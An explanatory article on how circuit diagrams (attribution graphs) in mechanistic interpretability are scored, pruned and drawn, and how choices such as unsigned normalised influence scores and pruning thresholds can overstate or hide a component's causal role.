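# How layout and encoding choices in circuit diagrams can mislead interpretability conclusions

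## What a circuit diagram shows and how one is made

A circuit diagram is a drawing of a *circuit*, a subset of a neural network's components and connections that, according to researchers, produces a particular behaviour. Boxes stand for components, and arrows for the effects of one component on another. These diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms a person can follow. A researcher might use one to argue, for example, that a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first arrives at Texas internally and only then at Austin.

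To make a circuit diagram, software computes a very large table of numbers and discards most of it, and people then merge, arrange and label what remains. Each step involves choices, and a choice can make a component look more important in the diagram than it is in the network. Because the diagrams resemble wiring plans, readers can easily mistake them for direct copies of the network.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a prominent recent type of circuit diagram called the *attribution graph*. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Other groups soon rebuilt the method for openly available models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presents a free software library, and users of the website Neuronpedia made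 more than 7,000 graphs within months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team shifted substantially over the past year from taking models apart completely towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, though outside researchers continue to build on the graphs.

### Features, transcoders and the replacement model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The layers between the input and the scores are of two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with large collections of simple units called neurons.

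Individual neurons often make poor boxes for a circuit diagram because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore tend to train an auxiliary network, a *transcoder*, to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. The transcoder does this through a much larger set of units, called *features*, and training keeps only a few of them active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or the name of a state, and others raise the logits of particular tokens.

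A researcher names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The names are rough and sometimes wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check the names of addition features, because they could run the features on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a feature they had thought detected sums ending in 5 actually detects pairs in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

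Transcoders come in two main designs, and the choice between them affects what the diagram shows. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder has features that take their input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, so a signal the model repeats over many layers may show up as one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The cross-layer graph is far more readable, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model itself runs through a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another, this graph hides that chain.

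Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces the *replacement model*, which only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built with the largest cross-layer transcoder (10 million features) predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded completions the original was very confident about. To study a given prompt, researchers therefore build a local version. At every MLP layer, they add back the exact difference between the true output and the transcoder's output, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The local version then gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

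Researchers still dispute whether learned features are the right unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly on MLP neurons and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as one common kind of learned feature. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Two diagrams of the same behaviour could therefore have quite different units in their boxes.

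### The attribution graph of an acronym

An attribution graph describes one prompt. The standard example from Ameisen and colleagues is an invented organisation: the prompt reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the 18-layer model completes it with "DAG". (Strictly, the model's token is a lower-case "dag" after a special capitals token. The diagram has already tidied this up for the reader.)

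The graph has nodes of four types:

- token nodes, for the words and fragments of the prompt;
- feature nodes, for each feature active at a particular position, such as a "digital" feature on the word "Digital";
- output nodes, for the logits of likely next tokens;
- error nodes, for the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

Error nodes send arrows to other nodes but receive none, and nobody can interpret them. They mark where the explanation runs out.

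An edge, drawn as an arrow, stands for a direct linear effect of a source node *s* on a target node *t*. When the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight from source to target: the amount by which the target's input would rise for each extra unit of source activity, with attention patterns and the model's normalisation factors held fixed. For per-layer transcoders, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out for a model that handles images as well as text, w is a product of three things: the direction in which the source feature writes its output, the way the frozen model carries that output forward, and the direction to which the target feature is sensitive.

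The sum of all the edges that arrive at a feature is its *pre-activation*, the total input that determines its activity. In an invented example, a "Digital" feature has activation 4 and a linear weight of 0.5 to a "say D_" feature, which promotes D as the first letter of the completion. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. An "in an acronym" feature has a higher activation of 10, but its weight to "say D_" is only 0.1, so its edge is 1. A punctuation feature with activation 3 and weight −0.2 contributes −0.6. The pre-activation of "say D_" is then 2 + 1 − 0.6 = 2.4. If 2.4 exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active at that value; otherwise its activity is zero and it has no node in the graph.

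This accounting is exact within the local replacement model, which is much of the method's appeal. It is also specific to the prompt, because if the "Digital" feature were half as active in another sentence, the same linear weight would give an edge half as strong. Each edge measures how much its source contributed, and a strongly active feature can have a weak edge.

For the acronym, the graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for its initial in the correct position, which in turn promote a "say DAG" feature and the logit for the "DAG" token. Features for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that begins with N also promote that logit directly.

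### From computation to picture

Few people could read the raw graph, because around a hundred features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Turning it into a published figure takes five steps: scoring, pruning, grouping, placing and drawing.

*Scoring* gives each node an *influence score*, the total strength of all paths from that node to the output, calculated from absolute and normalised edge weights. *Pruning* removes the nodes and edges that fall below a cut-off called the *pruning threshold*. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine in ten nodes. Sometimes selection begins even earlier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computed incoming edges for at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

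*Grouping* merges features that play a similar role into one box, called a *supernode*. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they share a box because only the initial D matters here. Grouping is mostly manual. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time to fully annotate one graph at one to two researcher-hours and proposes using a language model instead.

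*Placing* assigns each box a position on the page. The acronym figure has the prompt at the bottom and the completion at the top, so readers follow it upward. Horizontal position is less reliable. In the version of the figure that shows experimental results, Ameisen and colleagues warn that a box's position may not match a token's position in the sentence. Finally, *drawing* applies an *encoding*, a rule that turns a number into a visual property such as line width or arrow colour.

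In practice, researchers follow this order loosely. The software lays out the pruned graph first, and the researcher groups features while looking at it, so the initial layout may affect which features the researcher notices and merges.

The process produces two very different pictures, both called attribution graphs. One is interactive, opens in a browser, and often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. In the version that Hanna and colleagues distribute, one pane shows the whole graph, another lists the nodes that most affect the selected node or are most affected by it, and a third shows text examples for the selected feature. The researcher uses a fourth pane to collect the nodes that seem to matter and group them into supernodes.

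The other picture is the schematic printed in a paper, which shows a few labelled boxes connected by arrows. Lindsey and colleagues call such figures "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and they link each one to its interactive counterpart. They also tell readers that the interactive version takes time to learn and isn't needed to follow the paper. Most readers probably skip it and form their view of the circuit from the schematic alone.

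### Three meanings of importance

When someone says that a node in such a diagram is important, they may mean any of three things.

The influence score measures how much of the signal reaching the output passes through a node, according to the replacement model. Software can compute it from the graph without running the original model again.

*Causal effect* is how much the original model's output changes when someone alters a component. Researchers usually measure it by *ablation*, which removes the component or replaces its activity. Some earlier circuit diagrams used this quantity, or an estimate of it, as the weight of each feature; Hanna and colleagues describe that weight as the change in the model's performance if the feature were set to zero. In an attribution graph, a node's influence score determines whether it survives pruning, so a reader used to the older diagrams could easily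 mistake that score for a causal effect.

*Visual prominence* is how strongly a component stands out on the page through its position, size, colour or connections. It depends on the reader as well as the figure.

A diagram leads to *overestimation* when a component's prominence or influence score exceeds its causal effect. These three have no common unit, so they have to be compared by rank or share. A node whose influence score is in the top tenth, or one drawn in the centre with many arrows, is overestimated if altering it in the model changes the output less than altering most other nodes does.

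The schematic of the acronym graph gives a box to "say _A", the step that promotes an A in second place, and a reader would naturally assume that this step is as necessary as its neighbours. But when Ameisen and colleagues pushed the activity in that box to the negative of its normal value, the logit for "DAG" barely moved. They explain that the box contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that it influences the output only through another box. An effect appeared when they pushed five times as hard. The box therefore represents a real step, but the figure makes it look more important than it is at ordinary strengths.

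A graph can also understate a word's role. In the same graph, the word "National" has minimal influence on the output, although the model must somehow take account of the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which their method treats as given. A low influence score in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover some of these attention effects.

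The people who make these graphs acknowledge their limits. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs "provide hypotheses about mechanisms" in the underlying model. Researchers must then test these hypotheses by intervening in the model, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its public software release, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. A 2025 review of the field, with contributions from Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers at five organisations, notes that a graph traces one execution, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but cannot directly show how it adds numbers in general.

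Patel and colleagues likewise treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. In their example, attribution graphs and some interventions first suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it. Researchers have since needed separate studies to work out when and how language models plan this way.

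## How nodes and edges are scored before anything is drawn

The influence score calculation starts from the graph's signed edge weights but discards their signs and absolute sizes. Ameisen and colleagues published the procedure as pseudocode in an appendix, and later tools have largely copied it.

In an example graph with five nodes, the output L, which is the logit of the model's answer, receives +10 from feature X, −9.5 from feature Y and +1 from feature Z. X and Y get all their input from the same earlier feature, U. If we leave out token nodes for simplicity, L's value is 10 − 9.5 + 1 = 1.5.

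### From edge weights to influence scores

The software first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, so that Y's −9.5 becomes 9.5. It then divides each edge by the total of all edges arriving at the same target:

normalised weight(s→t) = |A(s→t)| / (sum of |A| over all sources of t)

The absolute values of the inputs to L add up to 20.5, so the edge from X becomes 10/20.5 = 0.488, the edge from Y becomes 0.463, and the edge from Z becomes 0.049. U is the only source for X and for Y, so the edges from U to X and Y both become 1, whatever they were before.

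U has no direct edge to L, but it influences L along two paths. A path's strength is the product of the normalised weights along it, so the strengths are 1 × 0.488 through X and 1 × 0.463 through Y. U's influence on L is their sum, 0.951.

In a real graph nobody could list the paths one by one, so the software uses a matrix. It puts the normalised weights in a table A with a row for each target and a column for each source. A itself contains all one-step paths, A² (A multiplied by itself) all two-step paths, A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total strength of all paths from any node to any other is therefore

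B = A + A² + A³ + …

Signals in the graph only move forward, so no path can loop and the series ends after the longest path. Multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + A² + …) then leaves only I, the identity matrix, because all the other terms cancel. It follows that the sum in the second bracket is the inverse of I − A, and

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where the subtracted I removes the zero-step "path" from each node to itself.

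Most graphs have several output nodes. By default, the library that Hanna and colleagues released traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. A node's influence score is the sum of its entries in B for the outputs, each weighted by that output's probability. The example has one output, which we can give a weight of 1.

A node's influence score is the chance that a random walk backwards from L passes through it. At each step, the walk chooses a source with a chance equal to its normalised weight, and it stops at a node without inputs. About 95% of walks pass through U and 5% through Z.

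| Node | Influence score | Running share of total influence | Change in L if the node is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.951 | 48.8% | −0.5 |
| X | 0.488 | 73.8% | −10 |
| Y | 0.463 | 97.5% | +9.5 |
| Z | 0.049 | 100% | −1 |

The last column follows from addition. Removing U silences both X and Y, which lowers L by 10 and raises it by 9.5, for a net drop of 0.5. Removing Z changes L twice as much, even though U's influence score is almost twenty times Z's.

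### Where the cut falls

The software sorts the nodes by influence score and computes the running share in the table. The pseudocode keeps every node whose running share is at most the threshold, which is 0.8 by default, so only U and X remain. U raises L by only 0.5, but the resulting diagram has one path, from U through X to L, and a reader would naturally conclude that U strongly promotes the answer.

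If the software instead keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 0.8, it also keeps Y, because U and X together reach only 0.738. The reader may then notice the opposing path, if the drawing marks negative edges as negative. Both rules remove Z.

The released library follows the second rule. Hanna and colleagues write in its documentation that it keeps the smallest set of nodes whose cumulative influence is at or above the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to an image generator, also keeps the smallest set, with a threshold of 80%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does the same with a default of 95%.

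The pseudocode's version may just be loose notation. The same listing uses the "at least" form for edges, and it multiplies B by the output weights on the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero if run as written. Except when scores tie, the two rules never differ by more than one node, which will usually be a minor one in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The library's rule doesn't protect opposing pairs in general either. With a threshold of 0.7, it would also stop at X. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

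The percentage is easy to misread. Ameisen and colleagues describe the retained nodes, "very roughly speaking", as responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits. But the node scores in the example add up to 1.95, not 1, because a signal that passes through U and then X is counted at both. Long chains therefore make up more of the total than short ones. Z supplies 4.9% of L's absolute input but only 2.5% of the total influence. If we add three more features in a row before U, each feeding only the next, Z's share of the total falls to about 1%, although it still supplies 4.9% of L's input.

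### The separate score for edges

Edges go through a second round of pruning, after the nodes. The software first normalises again, using only the nodes that survived, so that each target's remaining inputs add up to 1. It then gives each edge the score

edge score(s→t) = normalised weight(s→t) × score(t)

where score(t) is the target's influence score, recomputed on the smaller graph. An output node has no influence score of its own, so its probability takes that place. In terms of the backward walk, the edge score is the chance of using that particular edge. The software sorts the edges and keeps the strongest ones until they make up 98% of the total. With the default settings, the two rounds together cut the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

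The second normalisation makes the example worse. If only U and X survive, X is L's only remaining source, so the weight of the edge from X to L rises from 0.488 to 1, as if X supplied everything L receives. If Y survives as well, the edges from X and Y to L score 0.513 and 0.487, and the edges from U to X and Y score the same. All four edges stay, because the strongest three make up only 76% of the total score.

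After pruning, the edges into a node no longer add up to its input, and *DifFRACT* uses the size of this gap as a measure of the graph's quality. Here the gap is large, since the surviving edge from X has a raw weight of +10 while L's actual value is 1.5.

### What absolute values hide

The influence score takes absolute values, which hides cancellation. U has two large effects that almost cancel out, but the score adds them as if they had the same sign.

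Some features have strong positive and negative effects that cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron, in a small network trained to read handwritten digits, that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Liu and colleagues measured all 16,384 paths leading onward from the neuron and found strong positive and negative paths that cancelled. These paths were about as strong as those through which the neuron clearly raised the score for "9" and lowered the score for "8", so an unsigned score would rate the neuron about equally important for all three digits. They chose this neuron because it showed the pattern, so the example establishes that such cases exist but not how common they are, especially in the attribution graphs of language models.

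Even people who build on the method can overlook that its influence scores are unsigned. The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines influence as a feature's "(signed) contribution" to the output, but the procedure it cites, from Ameisen and colleagues, removes the sign in its first step.

Scores also depend on whether edges are summed before or after taking absolute values. An image generator works on many positions at once, so *DifFRACT* sums a feature's edges over all positions first, which cuts the number of nodes for image features about twelvefold. A feature that helps its target in one part of the picture and hurts it in another then ends up with a small edge and may drop out of the graph. This cancellation makes the feature look too weak, whereas in the case of U, taking absolute values first makes a feature look too strong. *DifFRACT*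 reports that cancellation did not seem to be the limiting problem for the features it examined, and it keeps maps of where each feature is active so that researchers can check.

### What normalisation hides

Normalisation removes the absolute size of a node's input, so each target's sources share exactly 1 unit of credit whether the target's inputs were large or small.

Suppose an output gets +1 from each of two features, T and V, for a total of 2. V has one source, S, which contributes +1. T has two sources, P and N, which contribute +10 and −9, so T is also 1. The output's credit is split evenly between T and V. S gets all of V's half, for a score of 0.5, while T's half is split 10 to 9 between P and N, for scores of 0.263 and 0.237. Removing S lowers the output by 1, but removing N raises T from 1 to 10 and the output by 9, so N has nine times the effect of S despite having less than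 half its score.

Normalisation can also overstate a source's influence. The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe add a learned constant, called a bias, to each feature's input, and no node in the graph represents it. The edges in *DifFRACT* also account only for a feature's input minus a bias. If a feature gets 9 from its bias and 1 from its only source, the normalised edge from that source is still 1, even though the feature would have been 90% as active without it.

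### Why the designers might accept this

Pruning selects nodes for a person to inspect, and for that purpose losing an important feature is probably worse than keeping an unimportant one. Y lowers the answer's logit by 9.5, so an explanation of L that omitted it would be badly incomplete, but a ranking that favoured positive effects would put it last. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives this reason for using absolute scores in an older kind of circuit, whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. The paper concedes that choosing the highest signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better on the task, but says this would discard components that matter because they work against the answer.

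Absolute, normalised weights also make "keep 80%" well defined, because no node can score above 1 and the running share can only rise. With signed weights, X alone would account for 667% of L, and Y would bring the running total back down to 33%. Signed shares also become unstable when inputs nearly cancel. For example, P's share of T would be 10 and N's would be −9. Because these factors multiply along a path, a few such nodes in a row could produce very large scores from modest effects.

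The score works to some extent. In a check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

### What signed or contrastive scores would change

A signed score would add up the contributions along all paths and keep their signs. In the first example it gives U 0.5, X 10, Y −9.5 and Z 1, which exactly match the effects of removal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), on reading a model's computation directly from its weights, argues for this method over replacing signed contributions with magnitudes, and notes that signed contributions can be added even when paths share edges. It also explains that the scores stop matching the effects of removal in a real model because removing a component changes what the remaining ones compute.

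Signed scores would also have a blind spot. U would now rank last by size, so a diagram with three features would show X, Y and Z without showing that X and Y have a common source. That may be the most interesting fact in the graph for anyone who wants to know how the model works.

Tests on the older kind of circuit also suggest that neither choice is reliably better. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, observed that ranking edges by absolute score can select too many negative ones and make the circuit match the full model less closely. They reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the strongest positive edges and measured the mismatch over a range of circuit sizes. On a task in which GPT-2 must work out who receives an object, the mismatch fell from 0.041 to 0.022. Across all six model-task pairs, however, it fell in three and rose in three.

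A better remedy may be to report both U's gross effect, which ignores signs, and its net effect. These are 19.5 and 0.5, and the gap between them shows that positive and negative effects are cancelling. Liu and colleagues measure individual paths, so both numbers can be calculated. Their search finds the strongest paths without listing them all, and it ran on a laptop for a network with about 10²⁸ paths. They have applied the approach to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, both much simpler than a language model.

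Contrastive scores trace the difference between two logits, so the graph shows why the model preferred one token to another. Suppose a rival output M also gets +10 from X and −9.5 from Y, but nothing from Z. The standard procedure scores influence on both outputs and again puts U, X and Y at the top. For the difference L − M, the edges from X and Y are zero, and Z gets all the influence, which is correct because Z is the only reason the model prefers L. The library from Hanna and colleagues can trace such differences, but by default it traces the likely tokens separately.

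Contrastive scoring helps only with influences that the two outputs share. If M received nothing from X or Y, the contrastive scores would be the same as before and U would still come first. The method also needs a sensible alternative output to compare against. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive scores, with a different way of tracing influence, to study the mistakes of small open models in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They looked for the token where an answer first went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They found a clear pair in only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

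## How the picture changes with the pruning threshold

Whatever score the software uses to rank nodes and edges, someone has to choose where to cut off the ranking. A modest change in the cutoff can more than double the size of the diagram.

### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues compared four node-pruning thresholds on the graph for a prompt about another invented organisation. The prompt reads "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the model completes it with "SG". For each pruned version, they calculated a *completeness score*, the share of influence-weighted node inputs that comes from retained, non-error nodes.

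The software calculates what fraction of each node's input comes from nodes that are still in the graph and aren't error nodes. It averages these fractions into a score, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Everything that pruning removed counts as error, so the score falls as the graph shrinks.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score | Completeness gained per 10 added nodes |
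|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 makes the graph almost nine times as large. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that added nodes contribute less as the threshold rises, but four points from one short prompt don't show an obvious place to stop. The admittedly arbitrary default of 0.8 leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained.

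The four graphs are consistent with one another because they come from the same ranking, cut at different thresholds. The 27 nodes in the smallest graph also appear in the other three, with the same influence scores. But a feature that looks like a main part of the mechanism among 27 boxes looks like a detail among 236, and a reader who sees only one of the graphs can't notice the difference.

A graph with a high completeness score can still be wrong. The score uses the same unsigned weights as the influence score, so it can't show cancellation like U's in the earlier example.

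### The defaults people inherit

Many users probably never change the thresholds, so the defaults matter. The library from Hanna and colleagues defaults to the same values Ameisen and colleagues used, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. By default, it also limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes before pruning.

The settings on Neuronpedia are less clear. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, a guide for people who upload graphs made elsewhere, gives 0.8 and 0.98 as example values. In a copy of the instructions for Neuronpedia's own graph server, the sample request uses 0.8 for nodes but 0.85 for edges, with a limit of 5,000 feature nodes. Neither page presents its values as the site's defaults, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* says users can configure the pruning settings. If the site normally uses the values in the sample request, tracing a prompt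 there will show fewer arrows than running the library on the same prompt.

A graph file doesn't have to record how the graph was pruned. Neuronpedia's format requires the prompt and the model name, but the pruning settings are optional and "only for information purposes". Another optional field sets the viewer's default pruning threshold, so the viewer may prune an already pruned graph again before displaying it.

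### The same percentage, different sizes

An 80% threshold sets how much influence the graph keeps, so the number of nodes depends on how the influence is spread. Suppose ten features contribute to an output. If the top three have 50%, 20% and 10% of the influence, those three reach the threshold. If each feature has 10%, it takes eight. The second diagram has almost three times as many features and looks more complicated, although both started with ten.

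*DifFRACT* measures this effect in an image generator that processes text and image in two separate streams. Each graph explains the activity of one target feature in one of the streams. The paper applies the same 80% pruning rule to all the graphs, 51 for image features and 35 for text features.

| Median per graph | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before merging positions | 10,356 | 4,092 |
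| Nodes after merging positions | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

The image graphs are much larger than the text graphs before pruning but smaller afterward. *DifFRACT* attributes this reversal to a few strong features having most of the influence in the image stream, while many features have a moderate share in the text stream. Someone comparing only the pruned graphs could easily conclude that far more computation goes into a text feature than into an image feature. The difference in how influence is spread is real, but the size of a pruned graph is a poor measure of how much computation took place.

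Limits applied before pruning also affect the size of the pruned graph. *DifFRACT* computes incoming edges for at most 1,000 nodes per graph, choosing the most promising ones first. In a test on 30 targets with the same pruning rule, raising this limit from 500 to 1,500 increased the average pruned graph from 317 nodes to 652. The larger graphs were only slightly better at predicting the effects of ablation in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.691 instead of 0.658. The limits of 7,500 and 5,000 feature nodes in the language-model tools could also affect graph size for long prompts, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

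### One cut-off or one per layer

Researchers must also choose whether to apply one cut-off to the whole graph or a separate one to each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues' software supports both. It can apply a global threshold, which keeps every edge stronger than a fixed value. With a per-layer threshold, it sorts the edges between each pair of layers by strength and keeps the strongest until they make up a fixed share of that pair's total strength.

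The edges between one pair of layers might have strengths of 10, 8 and 2, and those between another pair 1, 0.8 and 0.2. A global threshold of 1.5 keeps all three edges of the first pair and none of the second, so the second pair seems to do nothing. Tan and colleagues then discard every node left without a path to the output. If the missing edges were the only route to the output from an earlier part of the graph, that part disappears as well.

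A per-layer threshold of 90% keeps the two strongest edges between each pair of layers. No layer vanishes, but the diagram now has two arrows for each pair, even though those in the second pair are only a tenth as strong. Unless the drawing shows this difference, readers will overestimate the second pair.

Tan and colleagues recommend the global version when strengths are comparable across layers and the per-layer version when they differ substantially. Ameisen and colleagues' procedure is closer to the global version because it ranks all nodes in one list, though by normalised influence instead of raw strength. *DifFRACT* applies its 80% threshold separately to the text and image streams. Text features are concentrated in the early layers and image features dominate the later ones, so a shared ranking could remove whole regions that take part in the circuit.

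*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ad hoc cut-offs can sever paths and miss inhibitory edges. It proposes a single global threshold with a statistical test that limits the chance of including edges by mistake. This would at least replace a hand-picked percentage with a stated error rate.

### Which edges survive a change of settings

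Another response to arbitrary thresholds is to prune the same graph many times and see what stays. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tried this on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B with 50 prompts and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with 20. The prompts were short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia. Each combination of a node threshold and an edge threshold gives one pruned graph, or *view*, and the stability of an edge e over B views is

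s(e) = (number of views that contain e) / B

Parekh calls an edge "core" if it is in every view, "contingent" if it is in at least half but not all, and "noise" if it is in fewer than half. The core edges form the *consensus circuit*. Once the full graph exists, this takes only 0.19 seconds more.

Parekh compared the views using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two graphs share by the number that appear in either. Across all pairs of the nine threshold combinations, the index averaged 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two graphs of equal size with an index of 0.33 share about half their edges, so a researcher who chose a different combination could have published a substantially different circuit for the same prompt.

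#### Why nested thresholds prove nothing

Agreement between views is only informative if the views could have disagreed. Parekh's first three settings had node and edge thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.98, and 0.9 and 0.99. Each setting is looser than the one before on both counts, so each graph contains the previous one entirely. The edges common to all three are then simply the edges of the strictest graph, and the other two contribute nothing. The consensus did match a single view on all 70 prompts. (The results section calls that view the loosest, which must be a slip.)

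Parekh's remedy is to raise one threshold while lowering the other. A setting of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 keeps more nodes but a smaller share of their edges, so neither graph contains the other. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single view on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

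Parekh also used a 5×5 grid of node and edge thresholds to study how stability is distributed. The grid brings back part of the problem, because one of its 25 settings is the strictest for both nodes and edges, and the consensus can't contain any edge that this setting removes.

#### Why stability depends on the grid

An edge's stability is the share of tested settings in which it survives, so the same edge in the same model can be classified differently depending on which settings the researcher chooses. For example, suppose only the node threshold varies and an edge survives whenever it is 0.8 or higher. With node thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the edge has a stability of 2/3 and counts as contingent. With 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it survives every time and counts as core. With 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its stability is 1/4 and it counts as noise.

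Parekh acknowledges that stability is a frequency that holds only for the chosen family of settings. The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that repeats an analysis on random subsamples of the data. A few hand-picked thresholds aren't a random sample, so the method's guarantees about false discoveries don't apply. In one of Parekh's checks, using a different set of three thresholds increased the consensus from 625 edges to 887.

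An edge's stability also largely reflects its influence, because every setting prunes by influence. Edges that survived all 25 settings in the grid had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. In the earlier example, U and X survive at every node threshold from 0.6 upwards under the library's rule, so the edge between them would count as core even though removing U barely changes the output. Parekh found only a weak rank correlation, 0.29, between the stability of edges and an approximate measure of their ablation effect.

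#### What the consensus circuit achieved

According to Parekh, the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union of all views but keeps a comparable amount of influence. With nine crossed settings, it retained 81% of the full graph's total absolute edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama.

The consensus retained more influence than random selections of equally many edges from the union on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts with nine settings, but on only 20 with five. This is puzzling because a small random selection should almost never come close to the consensus if the measure simply adds up edge weights. The best single setting for each prompt, chosen in hindsight, also beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts, though by a small margin.

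The strongest evidence comes from *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. For 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activity of the consensus nodes with their activity from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the logits shifted towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for the same number of nodes with similar influence scores. Patching every node in the union produced a shift of 34.2, so patching the consensus nodes alone produced 57% of that shift.

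This is good evidence that the selected nodes matter in the model, but it is less clear whether it supports the consensus method. The appendix lists the same gap of 17.8 between consensus and influence-matched nodes in a summary of tests with only three settings. The core circuit in that summary has 625 edges, the size given elsewhere for the nested settings. The circuit that passed the patching test was therefore probably just the strictest of three nested views, which a single strict threshold could have produced. Parekh's method is more convincing as an easy way to mark which arrows in a diagram depend on the cut-off.

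### Comparing the circuits of two models

Extraction choices also affect claims that two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They wrote the proof rules themselves, so they knew which simple rules each harder proof combined. They mainly compared two *checkpoints*, or saved versions of a trained model, one of them ordinary and the other from training that had forced 75% of the weights to zero.

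They extracted three kinds of graph:

- the *core circuit*, a compact set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that still predicts the right step when everything else is ablated;
- the *extended support graph*, which also includes the components that read, route and write information around that behaviour;
- the *fixed-loss pruning graph*, which keeps the fewest top-ranked components, among the sizes tested, that hold the model's prediction error below a set limit.

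These graphs describe whole tasks and contain no transcoder features, so what Sheng and Fu found applies to attribution graphs only by analogy.

They grouped connections by layer and type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups from each checkpoint. On proofs that both models solved, the average Jaccard index was 0.163, or about three of the ten groups in common. Random draws that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155, so this pair showed no sign of a shared circuit beyond chance. At the other levels of sparsity, the overlap on solved proofs exceeded the random average.

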